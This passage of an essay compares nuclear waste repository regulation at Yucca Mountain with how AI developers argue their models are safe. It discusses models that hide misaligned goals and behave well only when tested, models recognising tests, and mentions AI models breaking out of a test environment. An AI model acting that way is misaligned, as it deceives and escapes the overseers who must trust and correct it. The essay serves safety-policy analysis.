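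EPA gave two reasons for not applying the 15 millirem limit throughout. First, calculated doses become less reliable over such long periods, so small differences between them mean less. EPA compared this to weather forecasts, which people can expect to be fairly accurate for tomorrow but not over the long range. Second, a separate limit for the first 10,000 years would keep attention on the repository's design and on the early period, when heat from the waste stresses the repository most.

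Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, gave EPA some support in testimony to the Senate in 2006, though he was speaking only for himself. He said the length of the period was closely connected to the choice of whom to protect. EPA's test assumed that somebody would draw water from the most contaminated part of the groundwater, a more cautious assumption than the committee had recommended. If EPA combined it with a million-year period and a 15-millirem limit, the whole test could become stricter than the committee had intended. Fri took no position on what the later limit should be.

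EPA required a repository at Yucca Mountain to keep doses within a limit for a million years, but it left the separate limits on groundwater contamination at 10,000 years because the Academy had made no recommendation about them and the court had not struck them out. Many people asked EPA to extend the groundwater limits too, but it declined to consider their comments.

### How other countries handled the distant future

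The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) compared national rules using answers from 24 organisations in 13 countries. Most of the rules date from 1991 to 2005, and countries may have replaced them since, but they are still useful examples of different ways to handle the same problem.

| Country | How far the requirement reached | How the test changed with time |
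|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No set end | Detailed calculation could stop once uncertainty made it pointless, which depended on the site |
| Canada | No fixed date; to the time of greatest harm | Goals for dose and risk continued to apply |
| Switzerland | No fixed date; to the time of greatest harm | Goals for dose and risk continued to apply |
| France | No set end | A firm dose limit for 10,000 years, then the same figure as a reference value |
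| Sweden | At least 100,000 years or one ice-age cycle, and at most a million years | Detailed calculation for 1,000 years, then illustrative scenarios, with less weight on calculated risk |
| Finland | Some discussion of safety expected even beyond a million years | Doses for at least several thousand years, then limits on release rates |
| Hungary and the Czech Republic | The lifetime of the facility, defined for example by the waste's declining radioactivity | Not specified in the comparison |
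| United States (Yucca Mountain, 2008) | A million years | 15 millirem a year to 10,000 years, then 100 |

Sweden applied the same risk limit to the whole compliance period, but the regulator relied on it less the further ahead it looked, because the calculated risk became harder to trust. It put more emphasis instead on whether the developer had used the "best available technique", meaning the most effective protection that did not cost an unreasonable amount. The developer might have to explain each important design choice and how it affected safety, which it can do today even for a barrier that matters only in 50,000 years.

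For the period after about 10,000 years, the Finnish regulator limited how much of each radioactive substance could leave the rock each year, instead of limiting the dose to people. To calculate a dose, the developer has to know where people will get their water, what they will eat and how much the groundwater will dilute a leak, and permafrost and ice sheets could change all of this. The regulator set the release limits to match the original risk limit, based partly on natural flows of radioactivity and partly on its own assumptions about people and their surroundings. As the Nuclear Energy Agency points out, the uncertainty about future people remained, but the regulator had taken responsibility for it. The developer had to answer only for the repository and the rock.

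A European research project called SPIN recommended a similar sequence. It preferred doses for the first several thousand years, then the concentration of radioactive material in surface water for up to several tens of thousands of years, and finally the flow of radioactive material out of the rock. Each step removes a part of the calculation that has become guesswork, but it also makes the result a less direct measure of harm to people.

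### When to stop calculating

Where no rule sets an end date, the developer has to decide when to stop. The Nuclear Energy Agency lists five factors to take into account:

- how uncertainty about the repository grows with time;
- how the hazard of the waste declines;
- when the calculated dose or risk reaches its peak;
- whether the calculation runs for long enough to include slow processes, such as erosion, and rare events, such as major changes in climate;
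- what the public and other interested parties are worried about.

The agency gives no formula for combining them, and they can conflict. For instance, the peak may come after the model's assumptions have stopped being reliable. In a Swiss study called Project Opalinus Clay, the waste agency Nagra extended its calculation to ten million years but shaded its chart beyond one million. The shading warned readers that the later figures described the model's behaviour and might mean little as estimates of actual risk.

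The declining hazard doesn't give regulators an obvious time to end the compliance period either. In the same study, after about a million years, the spent fuel was less toxic if swallowed than the amount of natural uranium ore that would fill the repository's tunnels. The Nuclear Energy Agency cautions that natural ore is not necessarily safe, and that the comparison often leaves out radiation from waste that erosion has exposed at the surface.

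The calculations in the safety studies the agency reviewed covered anything from 10,000 to 100 million years, although a million was becoming common. The agency's main argument against stopping early is that the developer may miss something that could improve the design. Members of the public are often most concerned about the first few hundred years, so the agency recommends explaining that period especially clearly, which doesn't require a shorter calculation.

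### Whether later people can have weaker protection

The strongest objections to the 350-millirem limit were about fairness. In a 1995 collective opinion, the Nuclear Energy Agency had said that waste managers should give future generations at least the level of safety people accept today, and that there seemed to be no ethical basis for treating harm as less serious because it happens later. The International Atomic Energy Agency took a similar position that year.

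In 1997 the National Academy of Public Administration, a separate body from the National Academy of Sciences, proposed a principle it called the chain of obligation. Under it, each generation's main duty is to the people alive and the generations that come next, and concrete near-term hazards have priority over long-term ones. The next generation then has the same duty to its own successors. The Academy still expected people to consider the distant future. It described every generation as a trustee for later ones, and said that none should deprive its successors of a comparable quality of life.

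Others emphasised what the present generation can do. The Nuclear Energy Agency cites a 2004 report by KASAM, Sweden's advisory council on nuclear waste, which argued that our capacity to take responsibility for future people changes with time because our knowledge becomes more uncertain. EPA relied on a similar idea when it proposed the looser limit in 2005, but admitted it had "struggled to reconcile the competing claims of confidence in projections and intergenerational equity".

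Part of this dispute seems to be about ethics but is about evidence. Someone can believe that a person in the year 300,000 matters as much as a person today, and also believe that a calculation of that person's dose is very weak evidence. Together, these beliefs support the approach of Sweden and Finland, which kept the same underlying risk limit and used other evidence to judge whether a repository met it. They don't obviously support a higher permitted dose, because if the true dose could be well above or well below the calculated one, ordinary caution is a reason to keep the limit the same or make it stricter.

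To justify the higher limit after the year 10,000, EPA must also show that long-range calculations tend to overestimate doses. It made a similar argument when it proposed using the median, saying that developers may add cautious assumptions to allow for uncertainty, and that a few extreme results can then pull up the average. But the final rule uses the average. EPA's better defence is that regulators around the world already treat 100 millirem a year as protective for people living today. If so, the later limit is not dangerously high, although the rule still allows people after the year 10,000 almost seven times the dose it allows people before then.

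Future people also cannot comment on a proposed rule or sue over it. In the 2004 case, a man living 18 miles from Yucca Mountain in effect sued on their behalf. The D.C. Circuit accepted that he was already affected because the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste nearby, even if no radioactive material reached his community for thousands of years.

### Applying the reasons to AI

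None of these regulators was thinking about AI, so any lesson for AI safety cases is an inference. Some of their reasons apply to AI much better than others.

Covering the time of greatest harm makes sense for a repository because engineers can try to calculate when that will be. The barriers gradually fail while the waste becomes less radioactive, and at some point the dose peaks. An AI model does not become less dangerous through a similar decay. If people keep finding ways to get more out of it, the risk may rise for as long as the model is available, although better defences elsewhere could reduce it. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the rise ends at the latest when the developer withdraws it, but the rise may continue indefinitely if the developer has published the weights.

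The complaint about the 1,000-year limit is still a useful warning for AI. In the earlier example, a model with a test score of 30 gains up to 2 points a month, so it could reach the danger line of 60 after 15 months. A 12-month safety case would expire three months before that. This is acceptable if the developer must make a new case or withdraw the model at month 12, but not if the old case lapses and the model stays in use. A developer could reduce the danger by publishing the date when it expects the model to reach the line, even though that date falls outside the claim period. EPA's 2001 rule required a similar calculation of the peak dose, and the D.C. Circuit rightly refused to treat it as a substitute for a limit. For AI, such a calculation would be more useful as a supplement, because a reviewer will still be there at month 12 to act on it.

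The limit of predictability applies less directly to AI. At Yucca Mountain, the Academy's committee could base the period on the stability of the rock, which is highly predictable, because the assessment assumed that people would go on living much as they do now. The closest equivalent in an AI system is the model's weights, which stay the same unless somebody changes them, but a claim period based on them would be far too long. A large part of the danger comes from what people do with a model, so assuming that they will go on using it as they do today would leave much of the risk out of the assessment. The period for AI has to depend on the least predictable thing the argument relies on, such as how quickly users discover new techniques.

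A developer should also say which prediction fails and when. For example, it could say that it has tested the model with the best tools available, expects much better tools within six months and cannot tell how much they will raise the score. This is more useful than "Nobody can see beyond six months", which is the kind of general statement that EPA made about long-range models in 2001, after the Academy had already explained which parts of the system experts could assess and for how long.

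EPA originally argued that the period must be long enough to tell a good repository from a poor one, and this argument is perhaps the most useful one to apply to AI. Suppose a second model scores 54 on the same test, and both models' scores rise by 2 points a month. After one month the scores are 32 and 56, and both models pass. After six months they are 42 and 66, and the second model fails. A reviewer using a one-month claim period would treat these two very different models alike. A period that almost any model can satisfy gives the developer little reason to leave a larger margin or add a safeguard, which is much like the problem that disturbed the judges in 1987.

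Consistency with other rules is a weaker reason for choosing a period, though reviewers can compare companies more easily if they all make claims over the same one. EPA first chose 10,000 years for releases from any American repository, partly because it doubted that anyone could predict geology for longer. It later applied the same period to individual doses, and then to Yucca Mountain, even though the Academy thought the geology there would be stable for about a hundred times as long, so one of the main reasons for the original choice no longer applied. Something similar could happen if AI companies adopted a six-month claim period because the European Code of Practice requires an updated report every six months. The Code sets that interval for reviews and doesn't suggest that a model will stay safe for that long.

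For an AI safety case, fairness to later generations mostly becomes fairness to later users. Nearly everyone who may suffer if the case fails in its eleventh month is alive when the developer writes it, so neither side of the repository dispute gives a reason to accept more risk in that month than in the first. The evidence about the eleventh month will be weaker, and its errors are likely to make the risk look too low. Long-range dose calculations for a repository may be too high because developers add cautious assumptions, whereas tests of an AI model often understate what it can do. The safety margin should therefore be larger later in the claim period.

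For AI, the chain of obligation is a stronger argument when it is about how to divide work over time. A developer can reasonably concentrate on the next few months and leave the months after that to a later review, if the later reviewers will have the information and the power to act. Repository designers cannot count on that after the repository closes, and neither can a developer that has released its model's weights.

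### Whether AI claims should change form with distance

Sweden and Finland asked for different evidence about the near and distant future, and AI developers could do the same. For the first few months of a claim, a developer can rely mainly on measurements, such as a test score well below the danger line. For the rest of the period, it needs a forecast with written assumptions that a reviewer can check. In the example, the key assumption is that the score rises by no more than 2 points a month. Beyond the claim period, any figure would be close to guesswork, and the developer might do better to describe what it will still be able to control: who can use the model, which systems it can reach, and how quickly the company can switch it off.

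Making a statement about control in two years' time, instead of predicting a test score, follows the Finnish approach of relying on something that depends less on unpredictable people. The weakness is that an AI developer would be relying on its own promises rather than on rock, as Finland did. Companies revise their promises fairly often, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic did with their rules on when to test. Control can also fail without any change of policy, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. A statement about control may therefore be no more reliable than a predicted test score, though it is easier to write.

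Two features of the repository rules would help in AI safety cases. Finland derived its later limits from the same level of risk as the earlier ones, so changing the measure did not lower the standard. An AI developer could likewise explain how fast it would have to withdraw a model to stay within its original objective. If misuse could cause a catastrophe within a day, a promise to withdraw the model within a week would not be enough. The shading on Nagra's chart showed readers which results to treat with caution. An AI safety case could similarly mark which claims rest on measurements, which are forecasts, and which only state the developer's intentions.

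Qualitative claims also have to be specific enough to turn out false. The Nuclear Energy Agency says regulators still need to work out how to judge compliance with qualitative requirements, and reviewers of an AI safety case would have the same difficulty with a promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards". Reviewers could check a promise to keep the model's weights on the company's own computers, or to be able to cut off all access within an hour.

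An AI developer that keeps control of its model doesn't have to argue as far into the future as a repository developer does. It can ask for permission to run the model only for the period that its measurements and forecasts support, and use the qualitative part of its argument to tell the next reviewer what to watch for.

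## How much proof is enough when the future cannot be forecast

After choosing a compliance period, a regulator must decide what evidence would show that a repository will stay within the limit for that long. Nobody can test a canister for a million years, so at Yucca Mountain the Department of Energy relied mainly on a performance assessment, a computer calculation of possible future releases across many scenarios and parameter values. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses repositories, then had to judge whether the calculation and the science behind it were good enough. Critics have argued since the early 1990s that such calculations cannot justify the conclusions regulators draw from them. AI developers face a similar problem when they have to say how confident they are that a model is safe, because there is no accepted way to measure that confidence.

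### How a performance assessment works

The work starts with a list of features, events and processes that might affect the waste, such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake or the slow corrosion of metal. The list for Yucca Mountain had 374 entries, which analysts then narrowed down. EPA's 2008 rule required them to ignore anything with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in a given year, and allowed them to leave out likelier events that would not significantly change the results.

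A chance of 1 in 100 million a year adds up to about 1% over a million years. EPA originally wrote the cut-off for excluding events as 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is the same annual rate, and it kept that rate when it made the compliance period a hundred times longer. If the analysts excluded ten independent events that each fell just below the cut-off, the chance of at least one happening during the period would be nearly 10%.

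It can also be hard to tell whether an event falls above or below the cutoff. EPA cites estimates ranging from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2 billion for the annual chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository. At the highest estimate, a disruption within a million years is more likely than not, while at the lowest, the analysts could have left volcanoes out. The department asked a panel of ten experts, whose combined estimate was a little under 2 in 100 million a year, so volcanoes stayed in the analysis.

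Next, the analysts linked models of each stage of a leak. Rain soaks into the mountain and drips into the tunnels, the canisters corrode, the waste dissolves, and groundwater carries it to a well about 18 kilometres away. The final model converts the contamination into a dose to someone whose location and habits put them among the most exposed people in the area.

Many quantities in these models are uncertain, including how fast the canisters corrode. The analysts gave each of 392 such quantities a range of possible values and drew 300 sets of values from those ranges, each set a complete guess at what the mountain and the canisters are really like. For each set, they calculated the dose over time, averaging over chance events such as the timing of earthquakes to account for aleatory uncertainty. The differences between the 300 results therefore came from epistemic uncertainty. The analysts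 took the mean of the 300 results at each point in time and compared the highest mean with the limit.

In the 2008 licence application, the mean dose peaked at about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years, against a limit of 15, and at about 2 millirem a year over the rest of the million years, against a limit of 100. Earthquakes and volcanic activity accounted for most of the dose. The NRC's staff concluded in 2014 that the application met the requirements for the period after closure, but the government had already stopped funding the project, and the NRC did not issue a licence.

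The department's 2002 environmental impact statement put the mountain's peak mean dose at about 150 millirem a year, roughly 480,000 years after closure, which is above the limit EPA later set. Before the 2008 application, the department revised its models, including those for corrosion, and adopted newer factors for converting radioactivity into dose. The later figure may well be better, but the estimate changed 75-fold in six years, which is more than the 50-fold gap between the 2008 result and the limit. Anyone relying on that gap has to believe that no revision of similar size is still to come.

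### Reasonable expectation

EPA adopted a standard called reasonable expectation, which does not require the department to prove that doses would stay under the limit. The National Academy of Sciences had advised that no analysis could amount to absolute proof. The NRC has to be satisfied, on the full record, that the repository will comply, while accepting that long-range projections are more uncertain. The department may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to quantify, and it should use the full range of defensible values rather than concentrate on extreme ones.

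The usual standard in American nuclear licensing is reasonable assurance. EPA avoided that phrase when it wrote its first disposal standard in 1985, because people associated it with a level of confidence that might not suit projections over thousands of years. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain require reasonable assurance for the decades when staff are handling waste and reasonable expectation for the time after closure.

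Pump designers and repository analysts have to deal with ignorance differently. A pump designer can assume the worst about every part, add a margin and test the pump. If repository analysts assumed the worst about everything for a million years, they would describe a mountain that nobody thinks is realistic, and they would learn little about which barrier to improve.

Approval requires a mean dose under the limit, but that alone is not enough. Even if the mean was far below the limit, EPA expected the NRC to examine the department's data, assumptions and models and to state what it could and could not conclude from them.

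Regulators in other countries rely less on calculated doses. EPA quotes a 2007 survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency, which found that they treat these doses "not as predictions but rather as indicators or measures of protection". The British government thought it inappropriate to accept or reject a facility based on a fixed risk limit for the period after control of the site ends, and preferred a target to guide the design. EPA accepted much of this reasoning, but it had to set a limit that a repository could pass or fail. Whether the department may build therefore depends partly on a figure that hardly anyone regards as a prediction.

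EPA used a simplified model of the site to try to measure how quickly the calculations become less certain. It removed the titanium drip shields, which keep water off the canisters, and assumed that just enough canisters had failed to give a mean dose of 15 millirem a year at 10,000 years. It then ran the model forward to the time of peak dose without letting any more canisters fail. The spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results grew about a hundredfold. This understates the growth in uncertainty, because EPA left out uncertainty about further canister failures, which strongly affect when the dose peaks.

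EPA used this growing uncertainty to justify its looser limit after the year 10,000. But if a model can't reliably distinguish 15 from 100, it may not be able to distinguish 100 from 500 either, and passing the test is then weaker evidence of a repository's safety than it seems.

### What a mean can hide

Suppose experts disagree about how water moves through the mountain around a repository. They give 90% probability to a model that predicts a peak dose of 1 millirem a year and 10% to a model that predicts 500. The mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 500 = 50.9 millirem, which is below a limit of 100. Yet if the second model is right, the peak dose is five times the limit. The experts would have to give the second model a probability of almost 20% before the mean exceeded the limit.

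There is still a good argument for using the mean. EPA assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5.75 in 10,000 for every 1,000 millirem. On that assumption, someone who doesn't know which model is right faces the same annual risk as someone who receives the mean dose, about 3 in 100,000. EPA decided against using the median, which would be only 1 millirem.

But the person at the well in this example receives either 1 millirem or 500, never the mean of 50.9. The uncertainty is epistemic, so scientists might be able to find out which model is right before the waste goes in. Engineers might also be able to add a barrier that works under both models. A regulator who sees only the mean would miss both opportunities. The department could avoid this by reporting the two results separately, with the weights and the evidence for them. That still wouldn't help with a third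 model that nobody has thought of, because it gets no weight.

### The chlorine-36 dispute

A real disagreement of this kind arose over Yucca Mountain. In 1996, June Fabryka-Martin and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported unusually high levels of chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, in rock from a tunnel about 300 metres down, roughly the depth of the planned repository. A little chlorine-36 occurs naturally, but nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s put far more into the atmosphere, and it fell with the rain. If the chlorine in the samples came from those tests, some rainwater had reached the repository's level in less than 50 years. Models at the time assumed that most water took thousands of years to seep through the pores of the rock. The high readings were mostly near faults, which suggested that water was running down cracks.

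Daniel Metlay's *From Tin Roof to Torn Wet Blanket* (2000), a history of these predictions, describes how scientists came to believe that much more water was moving through the mountain than they had first thought. This mattered legally because the department's 1984 siting guidelines disqualified a site if groundwater was likely to travel from the repository to the outside environment in less than 1,000 years. In 1998 opponents petitioned the department to reject Yucca Mountain under this rule. The chlorine did not settle the question, because it had travelled down to the repository and not out of it. In 2001 the department replaced the guidelines for Yucca Mountain with a test based on the performance assessment as a whole. A single travel time is a crude measure of safety, but outsiders could check it much more easily than a calculation with 392 uncertain inputs.

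Later work cast doubt on the finding itself. The US Geological Survey led a study to check it, using new samples from the same parts of the tunnel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no sign of chlorine from the bomb tests, while Los Alamos again found some in samples it analysed. Crushing and rinsing the rock can release old chlorine that dilutes the signal, and contamination can create a false one, but the study's 2006 report could not explain the difference.

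Fast-moving water does not by itself make the repository unsafe. By 2008 the models included flow through cracks, and the canisters and drip shields provided much of the protection that kept doses low. The dispute is more useful as evidence about the method. If analysts draw 300 sets of values for a model in which water moves slowly, all 300 results will show slow water, and the narrow spread may reassure them even if the model is wrong. When evidence for a rival view appeared, experienced laboratories couldn't agree in ten years on whether water had moved quickly through the rock during the previous fifty. If experts give a rival model a weight of 10%, they should expect as much argument over that weight as over the model.

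### The critics and the assessors

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made the best-known philosophical objection in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because natural systems are open, meaning they always have inputs and processes that scientists don't fully know. Two different models can fit the same observations and then diverge, so a good match with past data gives a model some support but doesn't show that it will be right about the future. Oreskes and her co-authors thought models were most useful for testing ideas and finding where more research was needed.

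Shrader-Frechette had already applied a similar argument to nuclear waste in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She accused assessors of treating their failure to find a way for the waste to escape as evidence that there wasn't one, and of presenting value judgements as technical results. She favoured storing the waste where people could monitor and retrieve it, and postponing the decision about permanent disposal.

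In *Less Geology in the Geological Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1999), the geologist Rodney Ewing criticised the growing reliance on elaborate models and engineered barriers rather than on a site whose geology is simple enough to understand. When analysts link dozens of models, an error in one passes into the next, and nobody can compare the radiation dose they finally calculate with an observation.

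In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that an organisation has little relevant experience of handling. Clarke's examples include the oil industry's plans for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaska, which failed when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Clarke argues that the main effect of such a plan is to persuade the public and the organisation itself that somebody is in control.

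Two of the assessors, Martin Tierney and Rob Rechard of Sandia National Laboratories, replied to Ewing and the hydrologist Leonard Konikow in a published dialogue, *Performance Assessments of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (1999). They defended performance assessment as a way to organise what scientists know so that somebody can make a decision. They said it makes analysts write down their assumptions, where critics can attack them, and shows which uncertainties affect the dose and so deserve more research. EPA took a similar view in 2008. It acknowledged that nobody could confirm the projections by measurement, and quoted the Academy's advice that the only defence against the remaining uncertainty is "informed judgment".

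Assessors can also point out that the waste already exists. Leaving it at the surface has risks too, and Shrader-Frechette's alternative depends on future institutions continuing to look after the waste. Society has to choose between options that are all imperfectly understood, so showing this about one of them isn't enough to rule it out.

The critics are right that a dose calculated for the year 500,000 is not knowledge in the ordinary sense, and the assessors largely concede this when they call it an indicator. Clarke's charge is harder to apply to Yucca Mountain, because the analysis led engineers to add the drip shields in the late 1990s, after scientists realised that more water might reach the tunnels. A document meant only to reassure would be unlikely to change a design. Reviewers of an AI safety case could ask the developer what it did differently because of the safety case.

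AI developers can't use the assessors' argument that the waste already exists. A developer deciding whether to train or release a new model can wait. It may have commercial reasons not to, or fear that a less careful rival will release one first, but it created the need for a decision. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence from an AI developer than from a waste agency.

### Two views of an AI model

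The worked example on means carries over to AI, although the comparison is an inference. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year, or 100 in a billion, of a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose reviewers are 90% sure that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. If it is, they put the yearly chance of such a disaster at 1 in a billion. They think there is a 10% chance that the model behaves well only when it expects someone to be checking, in which case they put the yearly chance at 500 in a billion. The mean is about half the limit, but the chance under the second view is again five times the limit.

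However, if a capable model were hiding its goals, the chance of disaster would probably be much higher than the second figure, 1 in 2 million a year. The last row of the table uses 1 in 100 instead.

| | First view (90%) | Second view (10%) | Mean | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, millirem a year | 1 | 500 | 50.9 | 100 |
| AI model, chance of disaster per year | 1 in a billion | 500 in a billion | 50.9 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
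| AI model, more dangerous second view | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 | 100 in a billion |

In the last row, the mean is about ten thousand times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the second view. The mean would fall within the limit only if the reviewers were at least 99.999% sure that the model is not hiding its goals. No current test of alignment could justify that much confidence. The mean now reflects the danger, but it depends almost entirely on the weight given to the second view. Nobody knows how to estimate that weight, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to choose a small one.

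Regulators would need some care in applying the "reasonable expectation" standard to AI. Its advice not to rely on extreme values makes sense for a quantity like a corrosion rate, where experiments show which values are extreme. Hidden misalignment is different because it is a rival explanation of the same good test results. A developer could make its case depend less on the weight given to each explanation by arguing that its safeguards would hold even if the model were misaligned. Testers can try to break a safeguard, which is easier than finding out whether a model is secretly misaligned.

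### Putting a number on confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster may predict a sunny day and add that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer might claim with only moderate confidence that a model poses no risk of cyberattacks, or claim with more confidence that damage above a certain amount is unlikely. The same trade-off applies to the length of the claim period, since a developer can usually be more confident about three months than about twelve.

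Barrett and colleagues tested the idea on a small part of a cyber misuse safety case, using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method. The part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95) or added the doubts (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%). With 95% confidence in each component, multiplication would give only 70% for the conclusion. A full safety case is much longer, and if it had fifty such components, even 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 70% overall.

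They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future. They also warn that the result assumes an argument whose components are independent and all needed for the conclusion. A developer can do better if several different lines of evidence support the same claim, so that if one fails, the others still support it.

To estimate probabilities for individual components, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, compare their reasoning and revise, and had language models play the experts. Outsiders can repeat this process and read the reasoning, which they usually can't do with a company's internal judgements. But the models may share the same blind spots and give the same wrong answer every time. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, and thought that much of the benefit came from searching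 for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. They recommend that people from outside the company take part in that search.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) is more pessimistic. It defines a high-assurance safety case as a thorough argument that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. It argues that the science is too immature to produce one within a few years, and that companies would not accept the necessary delay while competitors carried on. Honest estimates of a substantial risk would then be a more realistic goal. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will accept some delay, but they lasted only weeks.

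*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk "even over a horizon of months". For a nuclear waste repository, calculated doses are often considered much less useful beyond the year 10,000. If Cotra is right, AI developers reach the equivalent point within months.

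### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses most of its confidence in words. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Such misalignment would be a serious flaw that affects the model's behaviour in general and that Anthropic has failed to notice, which is roughly the second view in the example. Two of the four lines of evidence for the claim, experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests, each suggest that such a flaw is unlikely. The other two, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial and an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models, each suggest that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

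None of the four supports "very unlikely" on its own, so that conclusion has to come from combining them. This is reasonable if they are independent, and Barrett and colleagues hoped this kind of structure would help. But one problem could weaken several of them at once. If models can recognise tests and behave better during them, both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models that passed similar tests are less informative. Anthropic lists this problem among the report's limitations.

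The report also states that if the flaw existed, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 70%, there is a 0.6% chance that a model has the flaw and the safeguards fail to contain it. The chance of a resulting catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to be able to cause one and try to. But 0.6% is high enough that a lot still depends on another claim in the report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

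Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar position in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

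A reviewer can agree that a risk is low and still reject the evidence for it. For example, they might believe a bridge will probably hold because only bicycles use it, but think the engineer's calculations are poor. That belief is less useful for a safety case because it depends on the reviewer's general knowledge instead of the written argument. Under the reasonable expectation standard, the NRC would have to be satisfied by the record in front of it.

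Jurkovic and colleagues had limited evidence to review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. A licensing authority could normally demand the underlying data, and the company under review could not block publication of the findings.

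The October review was part of a pattern. In March, METR (2026) questioned the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence for its alignment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research and development.

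METR had much better access for its next review, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That makes the October conclusion look short-lived. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, that reason weakens as models become more capable, and better evidence about alignment or safeguards would have to replace it.

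## Fixed scenarios for what nobody can predict

A performance assessment needs answers to some questions that no research can settle, such as where people will live 50,000 years from now, what they will eat and how deep they will drill. Regulators have often written the answers into their rules as a stylised scenario, a simplified set of assumptions used as a test, not a forecast. For Yucca Mountain, EPA wanted to test whether the repository would stay safe after "meaningful disruptions" without making analysts study events that were "in some cases, fantastical", according to a passage quoted in NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

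Fixing a scenario ends an argument that could otherwise last the whole licensing process. It also means that nobody has to test the repository against other scenarios.

### The person at the well

The dose limit at Yucca Mountain protects what the D.C. Circuit called a "hypothetical person living adjacent to the site". EPA gave this person the average diet and habits of today's Amargosa Valley residents, and two litres of drinking water a day from a well in the most contaminated part of the groundwater. The NRC fixed the community's annual water draw at 3,000 acre-feet, or about 3.7 million cubic metres. This volume matters as much as the diet because it dilutes the leak. If people drew half as much water, the same leak would give them roughly twice the dose.

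Specialists call a fixed set of assumptions about people and their surroundings a reference biosphere. In its 2008 rule, EPA also told the Department of Energy (DOE) to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology will stay as they are on the day it applies for a licence, but that the geology, groundwater and climate will change. This rules out arguments by DOE that doctors will have learned to cure cancer, or by Nevada that people will no longer know how to test a well.

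Nobody expects society to stay the same for a million years, but the Nuclear Energy Agency reports a consensus that assumptions about the biosphere can be simple, and even unrealistic, as long as people agree on them. It also warns against careless comparisons between countries, because each programme makes its own assumptions.

Because the scenario fixes how the exposed person lives, DOE does not have to calculate doses for people who live differently. A community that pumped less water or grew more of its own food, for example, could receive a higher dose from the same repository.

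### One borehole at Yucca Mountain

People might also drill into the waste by accident, which regulators call human intrusion. The National Academy of Sciences' committee concluded that nobody could make a scientifically sound estimate of how often this would happen. EPA therefore specified the event and required DOE to assess only its consequences. DOE must assume that somebody looking for groundwater uses today's methods to drill a single hole through a canister and into the water below, and fails to seal it properly.

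DOE has to work out the date of the intrusion, which EPA's rule sets at the earliest time when a canister has decayed so much that the drillers would not notice hitting it. The usual dose limits then apply to the person at the well. DOE can improve its result by building a tougher canister, because that postpones the intrusion.

Fixing the scenario at a single hole ended the argument about probability. But DOE does not have to consider a second hole, and it counts only the radioactive material that water carries down the first one. It leaves out any waste that the drill brings to the surface, along with the dose to the drillers, because a designer can do little to protect someone who pulls up spent fuel but can do a lot to keep one pierced canister from ruining the groundwater. The scenario tests how well the design protects the groundwater. It does not measure how likely or how harmful a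 real intrusion would be.

### A climate that stays the same for 990,000 years

Climate is a different kind of unknown, because the geological record shows how wet the area has been but not when the next wet period will come. EPA decided that DOE could assume a constant climate from 10,000 years after disposal, and it left the NRC to set the values for that climate.

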